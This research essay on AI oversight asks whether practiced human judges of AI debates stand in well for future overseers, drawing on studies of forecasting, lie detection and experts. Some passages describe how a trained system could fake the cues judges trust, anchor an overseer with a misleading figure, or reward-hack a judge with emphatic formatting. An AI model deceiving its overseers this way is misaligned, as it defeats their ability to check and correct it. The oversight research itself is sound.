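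One reader of the post pointed out that if Bob can choose which answers to overturn after seeing the main question, he may be able to overturn every answer that bears on it, since the relevant questions could be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Another asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Someone replied that people's answers could be compared with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. That could reveal some of the judges' errors, but not those the larger teams share.

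## Does skill at judging carry over to new subjects?

Practiced judges are good stand-ins for overseers only if some of what they learn still works on unfamiliar subjects and against stronger systems. Debate researchers have barely tested this. Five judges who had practiced on stories later did well on computer code, but no beginners judged the same code, so the practice may have made no difference.

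Psychologists have studied similar questions for much longer. Their results suggest that people can apply general rules of reasoning to new questions, but learn very little about spotting liars even when it is part of their job. Nobody in these studies had to judge an opponent far more capable than any they had met before.

### When experience produces good intuition

Daniel Kahneman showed how often intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to the facts or to later events, and people must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

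Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions: they had valid cues and the chance to learn them. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because there were early signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. Stock traders lack valid cues, since any public information that reliably predicted a price would already have moved it. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding lack the chance to learn, because they have never fought such a fire. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler add that the two conditions are linked, since experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

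An overseer of a system stronger than any before it might face the problems of both the trader and the firefighter. Once judges rely on a cue, training a system against them rewards it for faking that cue, so the cue can lose its value, much as a useful tip does once the market absorbs it. Nobody will have had practice judging such a system, because it will be the first of its kind.

An environment can be predictable even when it includes an opponent. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an environment with valid cues, because good bets pay off more often than bad ones whoever is playing. Some cues in a debate are similarly stable. If a genuine quotation contradicts a debater's claim, training the debater won't remove the contradiction. A slow reply or an evasive tone has no such connection to the truth, so a debater can learn to avoid it. Experience at weighing evidence should therefore stay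 useful longer than experience at reading debaters, although a clever debater can choose genuine quotations that mislead.

The two conditions apply to intuitive judgments, which are made without deliberate reasoning. A judge who slowly compares a claim with a passage can be right about a subject they have no practice in. Practice probably matters more for quick impressions, such as a feeling that one side is dodging the point.

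### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "wicked" if experience in it tends to teach people the wrong lessons. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so gave them the disease.

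An overseer's verdicts could also produce the evidence that seems to confirm them. If an overseer trusts reports that discuss their own limitations, and developers train a system on the overseer's ratings, nearly every report will soon discuss limitations, whether or not the work is sound. The overseer will then think the system is improving.

Hogarth and two colleagues later gave a more general definition, quoted in Brooker's engineering blog post *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). They distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. An environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they don't.

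Practice can be wicked by this definition even when it meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The student debaters' judges had clear feedback and probably learned some real regularities. Whether those lessons would help an overseer depends on how closely the overseer's work resembles the practice.

A mismatch can mislead a judge even when nobody is trying to. Suppose a judge learns to spot a warning sign that appears in every wrong answer and in 4% of right ones. In a standard consultancy experiment, half of the answers are wrong:

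| | Practice: half of answers wrong | Real use: 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with the sign, per 1,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Right answers with the sign, per 1,000 | 20 | About 40 |
| Chance that an answer with the sign is wrong | 96% | 20% |

The sign separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both settings. But a judge who learned during practice to reject every answer with the sign would, in real use, reject four right answers for every wrong one.

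### Where professionals become experts

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that researchers disagreed about expertise partly because they had studied different fields. Those who studied decisions had looked mainly at fields where experts judge behavior, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked mainly at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

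He found evidence of real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, and livestock and soil judges. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and court judges performed poorly. Experts tended to do well when a task was repetitive and predictable, gave them feedback, and could be broken into parts. They tended to do badly when they had to judge human behavior or something that kept changing.

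Judging debates has features of both groups. A debate breaks a question into smaller parts, and practice sessions are repetitive and come with feedback. But AI systems keep changing, and overseers will often get no feedback. If Shanteau is right, experience should help more with judging whether a passage supports an answer, which is a question about a text, than with judging whether a debater seems evasive, which is a question about behavior.

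Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not others. For example, auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010), a chapter co-written by Len Dalgleish, likewise argues that researchers should assess experts on specific tasks rather than look for general competence. An overseer could therefore be excellent at finding honest mistakes in code but poor at finding deliberate sabotage.

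#### Knowing where a skill ends

Fractionated expertise would be less dangerous if experts always noticed when a task was beyond them. Klein was impressed by physicians who realize that a case fits no familiar category, and by engineers and weather forecasters who refuse to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman, by contrast, thought of financial analysts who know a company well and wrongly conclude that they can tell whether its shares are underpriced.

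Clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes may help experts know their limits. Judges in an experiment may have both, but an overseer who moves on to questions nobody can check would lose the feedback. A new system might also write so much like the old one that the overseer notices nothing unusual.

### Less than an hour of training for forecasters

The strongest evidence that people can learn to judge new questions better comes from the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers forecast political and economic events in four tournaments for the US intelligence community. They might, for example, estimate the probability that Russia would test an intercontinental missile before a certain date. Each tournament had 100 to 150 questions and lasted about eight to ten months.

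*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. The course taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates, update when new evidence arrived, and watch for common biases.

The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores. In the version they used, always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

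| Tournament | Forecasters | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 384 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 399 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 213 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 233 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest. A forecaster who always gave the correct outcome of a yes-or-no question a 56% probability would score about 0.39, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.34. But the training took little time, and the benefit appeared in every tournament, at both the start and the end of the season, even though the questions changed.

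#### Experience without training

Experience alone seemed to help much less. In the second tournament, untrained veterans of the first scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third, untrained veterans scored 0.36 and newcomers 0.33. Chang and colleagues found no significant benefit from taking part in an earlier year.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to veterans, because the project moved its best 2% of forecasters to a separate group each year. The forecasters also waited weeks or months to learn a question's outcome, while the student debaters' judges learned the answer right after a session. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a year of experience makes someone better than a beginner.

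Forecasters who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. Chang and colleagues treat this as a sign that focused practice helps, but people who update often also use more recent news, which could make their forecasts more accurate without improving their judgment.

In the final tournament, trained forecasters recorded which of ten principles they had used. Only one, comparing an event with similar past events, had a significant link to better accuracy. The advice about politics, such as identifying the most powerful people involved, had no significant link. Forecasters chose which principles to use, so the comparison may not have caused the better accuracy. But the result fits the idea that a general rule can be more useful on new questions than tips about a subject.

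#### Superforecasters

The project called its top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years over hundreds of questions, and concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". Selection may not explain all of their success, because joining an elite team may have made them better. Karvetski (2021) claims in *Superforecasters* that they remained superior for a decade, though he was writing for the company that sells their forecasts.

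In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether superforecasters were also good at problems unrelated to world events. In one problem, 10 of 1,000 people have HIV, and a test is positive for all 10 and for 40 of the others. The task is to find the chance that someone who tests positive has HIV, which is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The arithmetic is the same as for the warning sign above.

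| Problem | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cookies from one of two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracks in engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Balls from one of two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters did best on every problem. This shows that good forecasters tend to be good at other kinds of judgment, but not that forecasting made them better at it. They were also more intelligent and more open-minded than the average forecaster.

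The comparison between the other two groups may be more useful. The regular forecasters had taken part in the tournaments but had received no training in probability, and the undergraduates had no forecasting experience. The regular forecasters led the undergraduates by at most 13 percentage points, and not at all on the cookie problem. They were older and all had degrees, so practice may explain little of even this small difference.

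When superforecasters got a problem wrong, their answers were generally as far off as anyone else's. They did better as a group because more of them knew or applied the correct rule, and developers can teach a rule directly.

#### A world that doesn't fight back

The forecasters in these tournaments learned to rely on past frequencies, and nobody timed the events they predicted, such as North Korean missile tests, to make them wrong. A debater trained against judges who rely on past frequencies could learn to present exceptional cases as typical ones. The project therefore provides good evidence that people can apply general rules to new questions, but no evidence that these rules would still work against an opponent who studies them.

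### Years of practice at catching liars

Lie detection does involve an opponent. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with 24,483 judges in total, who had to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they leaned toward believing people.

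Professionals such as police officers were no better than laypeople at detecting lies. In 20 comparisons, the average difference was 0.03 standard deviations, in favor of the laypeople. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) also reports that people who assess credibility for a living do not outperform others, and that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies. Such small differences leave little room for finding natural lie catchers the way the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters.

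People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to look for. From four meta-analyses, Hartwig and Bond concluded that weak signs were the main problem, and that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching people what to look for. Debate relies on a similar idea, since an opponent who can point to a missing passage gives the judge a much better cue than a liar's manner does.

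Training helps a little. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies that had untrained control groups and found an average gain of a third of a standard deviation, which means the average trained person did better than about 63% of untrained people. Training made people better at detecting lies but had almost no effect on how well they recognized true statements.

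Lie-detection courses about what people said worked better than courses about body language or tone of voice, and feedback alone had only a small effect. Hauch and colleagues also cite an analysis of 13 samples in which more experienced people were no better at detecting lies (r = −0.08).

These findings count against relying on tells, but they don't show that practiced debate judges learn nothing. Someone watching a video of a suspect usually has nothing to check the story against, so the task is more like a session with a single consultant than a debate with genuine quotations. The liars were also people, whose behavior gives away little. Early AI models sometimes had much clearer tells, such as when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer but revealed the right one in a summary of the story. Judges can learn through practice to exploit such an obvious tell, but developers may remove it in the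 next model.

### What trial judges get wrong

Trial judges may have the closest existing job to judging debates, since they spend years listening to two sides argue. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave 252 Florida trial judges three questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

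The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, almost the same as the 1.24 averaged by the participants, mostly students, on whom Shane Frederick had developed the test. The judges' years on the bench had not made them noticeably better at catching this kind of mistake.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. Kahneman and Klein illustrate it with the average price of German cars. People give much higher estimates if first asked whether the average is above or below $100,000 than if asked the same question about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers have found large anchoring effects in the courtroom, and that people who fall for anchoring confidently deny it. A dishonest debater could anchor an experienced overseer by naming a misleading figure early.

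Two things limit what these results imply about practiced judges. Trial judges rarely learn whether they were right about the facts, so their experience is like practicing without being told the answers. They also took the test alone. In a debate, an opponent could point out that if the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. Most people can follow that correction even if they would not have thought of it, so debate might work with judges who make ordinary mistakes.

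### How far is the step to superhuman oversight?

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether skills transfer to very different situations. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, blamed part of the disagreement on researchers who used the same word for very different steps. They proposed six dimensions on which the setting for learning can differ from the setting for use. Applied to judges who practiced on stories, the dimensions look like this:

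| Dimension | Practice in the story experiments | Overseeing a superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Short stories | Code, science, safety assessments |
| Place | A research website | A company's own tools |
| Time | Days or months after learning | Possibly years after learning |
| Purpose | Earning a good score | Deciding whether a system is safe to use |
| Other people | Debaters and researchers | Colleagues and managers, perhaps impatient for approval |
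| Format | Short written arguments | Long reports, data, or an agent's actions |

The experiments in forecasting and debate tested much smaller changes. The Good Judgment Project changed the questions but kept the same kind of task and purpose. Khan and colleagues moved their judges from easy questions about magazine articles to hard ones about science fiction and changed almost nothing else. Success in these experiments is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a skill would carry over if all six dimensions changed at once.

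Barnett and Ceci also distinguished skills by what people have to remember. Using a method when told that it applies is easier than recognizing the right moment unprompted. In a debate experiment, judges know from the instructions that one side is defending a wrong answer. An overseer reading a routine report has to remember to be suspicious, perhaps after hundreds of reports that were fine.

None of the six dimensions covers the skill of the debaters. A judge who judged well on stories, then law, then medicine might still have met only debaters of ordinary skill. Researchers would need to vary the debaters' skill separately to find out how much it matters.

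### Which habits would last?

The judging habit with the best evidence is asking how often similar claims have turned out to be true, because forecasters who learned to do this were more accurate on new questions. An overseer could ask how often a system had been right on similar questions that people could check. But a new system has a short record, and it might behave worse on questions that nobody can check.

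The habit of waiting for the other side's reply should also stay useful as long as the honest side can find the flaw in its opponent's argument, but no study seems to have tested whether judges carry this habit to a new subject.

Judgments based on a debater's manner seem least likely to last. Human liars give only weak signs, and people learn little from them. Current models give clearer signs, but a stronger system could learn to reverse them, as with the invented tell that turned a practiced judge's advantage into a handicap.

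It is harder to say whether the habit of stating uncertainty carries over. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability improved forecasters' calibration, and the willingness to say "60%" instead of "yes" could be useful in any subject. But choosing the right number may depend on feedback in that subject. Weather forecasters, professional bridge players and bookmakers are all well calibrated, as Mellers and colleagues note, but each group is calibrated in its own field, where it gets regular feedback. A judge who is right about stories nine times out of ten when they feel sure might feel just as sure about a superhuman system's code and be right six times out of ten. If nobody could check the code, the judge could keep reporting 90% for years.

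## When do other sciences let novices stand in for professionals?

Economists and software engineers have argued for decades over whether students can stand in for professionals in experiments. Students are cheaper and easier to recruit than professionals. In *The Price of Using Students*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018) found that only 139 of the 1,752 participants (8%) in recent software engineering experiments in three leading journals were professionals.

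### When a difference in skill cancels out

Students can do much better or worse than professionals and still show correctly which of two methods is better. Falessi, Juristo and colleagues illustrate this in *Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals* with a pair of experiments from the 1990s. The experiments compared a scenario-based method for finding faults in software requirements with using a checklist or no set method. The experimenters tested students first and professionals three years later.

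| Share of faults found | Checklist or no set method | Scenarios | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 51% | 16 points |
| Professionals | 21% | 38% | 17 points |

The students' results would have overestimated how many faults professionals would find by about 14 points, but they were almost exactly right about how much the scenarios helped.

The arithmetic is simple. Call the students' results with the two methods A and B, so that their gain is B − A. If professionals score lower by the same amount d with both methods, their gain is

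(B − d) − (A − d) = B − A

and d drops out. If professionals score lower by d₁ with the first method and d₂ with the second, the students' gain is wrong by d₂ − d₁. Here those amounts were 14 and 13 points, so the error was a single point.

This depends on measuring gains in percentage points. The professionals improved by 81% relative to where they started, and the students by 46%. Large differences in skill can also create differences in gains, because a group that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by ten points.

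Economists have mostly found that students and professionals respond alike. In *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, Fréchette (2014) summarizes his review of 13 papers that tested economic theories on both groups. In nine of them, professionals responded much as students did. He also covers children, the elderly, rats, and pigeons, and concludes that most effects go in the same direction in every population, although their size can vary.

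Experience sometimes changed only how fast people learned. In one of the 13 papers, participants played managers who could pay bonuses to encourage their employees to work harder. Executives and undergraduates ended up with similar profits, but the executives reached them sooner. If the experiment had stopped early, the executives would have had higher profits.

### When the group changes the effect

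In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2002) found that students would have been a poor guide to the size of an effect in professionals. They compared 64 students with 54 people who worked on the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. In each of nine rounds, participants received 100 units of money and chose how much to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times their bet, and otherwise lost it. Betting all 100 units therefore gained about 17 on average.

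In one version of the experiment, people saw the result after every round. In the other, they chose one bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The bets were equally good either way, but they would feel different to someone who minds losing more than they enjoy winning. A single round loses two times in three, while three rounds together lose money only about 30% of the time, because one win more than makes up for two losses.

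| Average bet | Result after every round | Combined result after three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |
| Traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |

The traders' bets changed about two and a half times as much between the two conditions as the students' did, although Haigh and List had expected the bias to be much weaker in traders. Yet averaged across the two conditions, the groups bet nearly the same amount, about 57 units for students and 60 for traders. A researcher who had compared only these averages would have concluded that students were excellent stand-ins for traders.

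The result has some weaknesses. The "traders" included clerks and other exchange staff, and they were paid four times as much per unit to allow for their higher wages. The difference between the groups was also less clear in a second part of the experiment, where people bet their earlier winnings.

In software engineering, some methods have had opposite effects on less and more skilled developers, so a company that relied on results from students could choose the wrong method for its best staff. Sjøberg and Bergersen report that pair programming (two people working on the same code) helped junior developers but hurt senior ones. In another experiment, design patterns (standard solutions to common programming problems) were mostly harmful for students but mostly helpful for the most experienced professionals.

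Falessi and colleagues also cite a review of 21 experimental runs on perspective-based reading, in which people check a document from the viewpoint of a particular role. Professionals found more faults this way than with a checklist or no set method, but the technique had no consistent effect among students. This may be because the professionals actually held the roles that the students were only playing.

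### What kind of experience matters?

Experience in a market can weaken a bias as well as strengthen it. If researchers hand people one of two items at random and offer a swap, about half should accept, but usually far fewer do. In 2003, John List found that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market didn't show this reluctance. We can't tell from comparing dealers alone whether they had learned to trade or reluctant traders had left the business.

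It is also unclear what the dealers would have learned. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish uncertainty about which item to choose from uncertainty about trading itself, and suspect that the second matters more. If so, the dealers may have become comfortable with trading without getting better at judging what things are worth.

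Work habits can hurt professionals in a task that only looks familiar. In a 1985 experiment that Fréchette describes, nine professional wool buyers and nine students bid in a series of auctions, and the students made much more money. Prices fell sharply during each session, but seven of the nine buyers reported that they hadn't noticed. The buyers explained that real wool varies in quality, so they were used to ignoring price differences within a day. In the experiment every lot was identical, so this habit cost them money. The two groups also had different incentives, since the students had to write an essay on the exercise for their course, while the buyers knew only that the experimenter would announce the best trader. But the buyers' explanation of their mistake is convincing.

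Other professionals did better when the task resembled their work. In an experiment in China, textile managers and students played a game in which firms could hide how productive they were from a central planner to avoid tougher targets. The two groups behaved similarly overall. But managers who played the planner responded more sharply to firms' output when the instructions mentioned easy and tough contracts than when they used abstract terms. An experiment without context can therefore miss skills that professionals have.

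#### Job titles and familiar techniques

Software engineers have looked more closely at experience with a particular technique. *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?* (Salman, Tosun Misirli and Juristo, 2015) compared students and professionals using test-driven development, which means writing the tests for a piece of code before the code itself. Falessi and colleagues report that the two groups wrote code of similar quality when the technique was new to them. When both groups used their usual approach, the professionals wrote larger but less complex code.

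The students worked at a university and the professionals at a company. *Inferencing into the void* (2018), a commentary on Falessi and colleagues' paper, points out that nobody can therefore tell how much the people, the tasks and the setting each contributed to the differences.

Falessi and colleagues suggest that experience matters most when professionals can use techniques they already know. If a technique is new to everyone, students may do as well or better, because they may be more willing to learn it. By this reasoning, an experienced auditor or doctor might start as a beginner at judging AI debates.

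A more recent experiment is consistent with this view. In *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025) compared how well 62 students and 42 professionals fixed bugs in a version of Pac-Man. The students fixed 55% of their bugs and the professionals fixed 28%. The gap is smaller when measured in bugs fixed, about 2.2 per student against 1.7 per professional, because the students had four bugs to fix in 40 minutes and the professionals had six in 45. A pretend customer or manager also interrupted the professionals three times.

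The students had attended two training sessions and four earlier experimental sessions on fixing bugs, so they were arguably the more practiced group at this task. Romano and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the professionals already had the skill. But the professionals hadn't recently spent several sessions on the same kind of exercise. The least experienced professionals, from an office where the average was about two and a half years of work, did about as well as the students, but there were only 11 of them.

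The comparison measured only how well students and professionals did the task. Whatever explains the gap between them, we can't infer from it whether a new debugging tool would help both groups equally.

*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a literature review, calls simply dividing participants into students and professionals "a dangerous over-simplification". Falessi and colleagues want researchers to describe participants by relevant experience instead. Sjøberg and Bergersen prefer to measure skill directly, by giving everyone the same short task before the experiment and adjusting for the results. In their own studies, the correlation between experience and performance was only about 0.30, so experience accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in performance.

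Falessi and colleagues also warn that professionals may not follow an experimental method as closely as students do, because they are used to working in their own way. This was one of their more controversial claims, and when they surveyed other experts in software engineering experiments, no more than half of those with an opinion agreed. If they are right, a method could appear to fail with professionals because they didn't follow it closely.

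### Voters and jurors

Traits other than experience can also change an effect. The political scientists James Druckman and Cindy Kam argued in 2011 that a narrow sample misleads researchers when an effect depends on a trait that varies little within the sample. Suppose a campaign message about pensions raises support for a policy by two points among people under 30 and by 12 points among people over 60. Researchers who tested only students would find an effect of two points and could not tell from their data that age mattered.

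Researchers can avoid this problem even if their sample doesn't match the whole electorate. If it includes enough older people, they can estimate the effect for each age group and weight the results by each group's share of the population. If the message works equally well at every age, a sample of students is good enough.

The same problem can arise in oversight experiments. On the claims about COVID-19, for example, debate's lead over consultancy was much larger for judges with mainstream views than for skeptics.

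Real jurors usually have little or no experience deciding cases, so a student's lack of practice doesn't make the student a poor stand-in for a juror. The concern is that students differ from other jurors in age, income and life experience.

Suppose researchers use students to test whether jurors obey an instruction to ignore a piece of evidence. Students might convict ten percentage points less often than older residents, both with and without the instruction. Their verdicts would then predict conviction rates poorly but still show how much the instruction changes verdicts. But if older residents were less willing to obey the instruction, the students' verdicts would make it look more effective than it is.

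### Nobody can recruit the future overseers

Researchers in these fields could settle doubts about students by testing the people they wanted to know about, though this can be slow and frustrating. Falessi and colleagues mention an experiment that took a few months at a university but a couple of years at some companies. In another, 12 professionals at one site agreed to take part, but only four came.

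Even direct tests of experts don't always give a clear answer. Fréchette describes two experiments in which chess players played the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a shared prize grow. A player who reasons backward from the last move will end the game at once. Grandmasters who moved first always did so in one experiment and never did in the other. But economists could at least repeat the test, because there were more grandmasters to recruit.

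Researchers can't yet recruit people who oversee broadly superhuman AI systems, because no such systems exist. They can measure how much debate helps students, online workers or practiced judges, but they have no result from the target population to compare it with. In the formula above, they know A and B but can't find d₁ or d₂, so they can't check whether the difference between today's judges and future overseers cancels out.

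Developers have one advantage over economists, who could not select or train the wool buyers. Developers can select and train their overseers to resemble the judges who did well in experiments, although the overseers would face different tasks and a much stronger system.

Researchers can also look for results that hold across many kinds of subjects, as Fréchette does with rats, children and professionals. If debate beats consultancy with students, doctors, skeptics and practiced judges, its advantage is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one group. But this works only for traits that differ between the groups. Outside a few fields such as mathematics, no judge available today can practice against a debater far beyond the best human experts. If debate's benefit depends on how far the debaters surpass the judge, today's experiments have the problem that Druckman and Kam described, and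 recruiting a wider range of people won't solve it.

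## Which claims about oversight does each kind of judge support?

A group of judges may be a good stand-in for one claim about oversight and a bad one for another. To see why, it helps to write accuracy as a function of four things:

A(P, J, T, S)

Let A be the probability that a judge from population J reaches the right verdict on a question from task T, using protocol P, when system S argues. An experiment measures A for one population, one task and one system, usually under two protocols. A claim about future oversight concerns other overseers (J′), other work (T′) and a more capable system (S′).

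The gap between future accuracy and measured accuracy is the sum of three changes:

- change of judge: A(P, J′, T, S) − A(P, J, T, S)
- change of task: A(P, J′, T′, S) − A(P, J′, T, S)
- change of system: A(P, J′, T′, S′) − A(P, J′, T′, S)

Better stand-ins can reduce only the difference between an experiment's judges and future overseers. Even if experimenters could test the actual future overseers on short stories with today's models, they still would not know how the results would change with future tasks and models.

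Developers train systems on judges' verdicts, so a developer who replaces naive raters with practiced ones will also end up with a different system.

Researchers might want to make any of five claims, and each depends on A in a different way.

| Claim | In terms of A | Naive judges | Practiced judges | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people can do this | A is high for at least one group | A success is enough; a failure is weak evidence against | A success is enough; a failure counts for more | Bowman and colleagues: people did better with a model than either did alone |
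| Protocol P beats Q | A is higher with P than with Q | Fair support for similar tasks and systems | Fair support, and closer to trained overseers | Michael and colleagues: debate beat consultancy by ten points |
| Accuracy will be about X | A is close to X for future overseers | Poor support | Somewhat better, but only for similar tasks and systems | Michael and colleagues: 84% with debate, in their own setting |
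| Ordinary users are protected | A is high for all large groups of users | Can refute it; partial support at best | Almost no support | Liu and colleagues doubt that competing arguments would be enough |
| No strategy reliably fools the judge | A stays high even for the worst S | Can refute it but not establish it | Can refute it but not establish it | Buhl and colleagues need a version of this and leave the evidence to future work |

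### Some people can do this

To show that oversight is possible on some task, researchers need only one group of judges who succeed with the protocol and would have failed without it. These judges can be naive, and their success would also show that judges don't need months of training.

When practiced judges fail at a task, that is stronger evidence that the task is impossible than when naive judges fail, because trained people might still succeed where naive judges did not. Researchers who want to know whether a task is possible at all therefore have good reason to use the best judges they can find.

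Bowman and colleagues called their sandwiching study a proof of concept, and having few participants matters less for that purpose than it would for a forecast. Selecting the successful participants afterward is a greater danger. If 100 people guess at random on ten two-choice questions, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. Researchers can guard against this by testing the top scorers again on new questions.

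### Protocol P beats protocol Q

A comparison between two protocols is more likely to hold for a different kind of judge than a raw accuracy figure is, because a difference in judges' skill cancels out if it affects both protocols equally. Debate led consultancy by nine or ten points with both naive and practiced judges, so its advantage is among the better-supported results in this field.

It is less clear whether the lead would hold with a different system, though Michael and colleagues offer a reason for optimism. When they replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. They take this as evidence that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse.

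Proponents of debate would hope for this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. Debate went from two points behind to ten points ahead, but given the number of sessions, the standard error of that 12-point change is about eight points, so it could easily be due to chance. People and GPT-4 also differed in more than skill. GPT-4 quoted the story much less, and its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made it unusually bad at lying.

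The size of an advantage can also depend on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind weakened an AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts held up worst when it saw only an answer, better when it also saw a critique, and best when it saw a rebuttal too. The researchers conclude that extra turns of debate help more when the judge is weaker. If the same is true of people, researchers who use naive judges would overestimate how much extra turns would help trained overseers.

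The debater in this experiment also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent in its rebuttals. A researcher who compares protocols using untrained debaters won't see how each performs once debaters have learned to write like this.

### Accuracy will be about X

A forecast of accuracy is much harder to support, because it goes wrong if any of the three changes is large. Practiced judges are the better choice for such a forecast if future overseers will have similar training, but they help only with the change of judge.

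Michael and colleagues take their judges' accuracy "to represent debate's effectiveness" at helping people supervise a task with limited time and resources. That is reasonable for their setting, but they warn that debate might work differently on harder questions, on political or ethical issues, and with judges who already hold strong opinions. Their 84% accuracy figure comes from 19 people who judged debates about short stories, so we shouldn't expect the same figure for safety assessments of a superhuman system.

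Researchers could roughly estimate how wrong a forecast might be by measuring the same judges' accuracy on several unrelated tasks. If accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%, a forecast of 84% for another task would deserve little trust.

### Ordinary users are protected

Liu and colleagues doubt that AI systems could protect their users from false claims just by showing them arguments for both sides, as some people hope, because rhetoric swayed their naive judges even though an opponent could reply. They add that they had not tailored the rhetoric to each person, which a deployed system might do.

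Naive judges in a study, though, can be more careful than typical users. Liu and colleagues recruited only people with a perfect approval record on Prolific, offered them a bonus for the right verdict, and made them keep each turn of the debate on screen for a minimum time. They excluded 31 of 400 people who had failed a check on the story or had read faster than 400 words per minute. Many real users would not meet this standard. A trick that fools careful participants will probably fool hurried users too, and hurried users may also fall for tricks that careful participants resist.

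Users have some advantages over these judges, since they often know more about their own questions and can look things up. Researchers who want to claim that users are safe should therefore test people in something like their normal circumstances.

Average accuracy could still be high when one group of users needs protection. If nine users in ten reach 85% accuracy and the tenth reaches 35%, the average is 80%, even though one user in ten does worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

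Practiced judges provide almost no direct evidence about users. They matter indirectly if developers use their verdicts to train a model that misleads people less often, but the claim is then about the overseers' judgment and the model's behavior, not users' ability to spot falsehoods.

### If novices succeed, will professionals?

It is tempting to reason that if beginners can judge a debate correctly, trained professionals surely can. People also reason in the other direction, that if practiced judges fail at something, beginners have no chance. Both shortcuts rest on the same assumption, that practice never lowers accuracy:

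A(P, practiced, T, S) ≥ A(P, naive, T, S)

The assumption is plausible when the task and system are close to those in practice and beginners mostly make simple mistakes, such as misreading the scoring rule. Even then, it supports only those two inferences. We can't conclude that beginners would succeed because practiced judges did, or that professionals would fail because beginners did.

The assumption fails when practice teaches judges something that later makes them worse at judging. They may come to rely on a tell that a stronger system can fake, or become careless after hundreds of harmless requests. In the invented example of the tell, professionals scored 19 points below the beginners' 65%, so the beginners' score would have been wrong as a minimum for professionals.

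Training against the judges makes the assumption harder to check. Let S_N be the system that is best at fooling naive judges and S_P the one that is best at fooling practiced judges. If practice never lowers accuracy against any system, then

A(practiced, S_P) ≥ A(naive, S_P) ≥ A(naive, S_N)

The first step is the assumption. The second holds because naive judges do worst against S_N by definition. So professionals facing their worst opponent would do at least as well as naive judges facing theirs.

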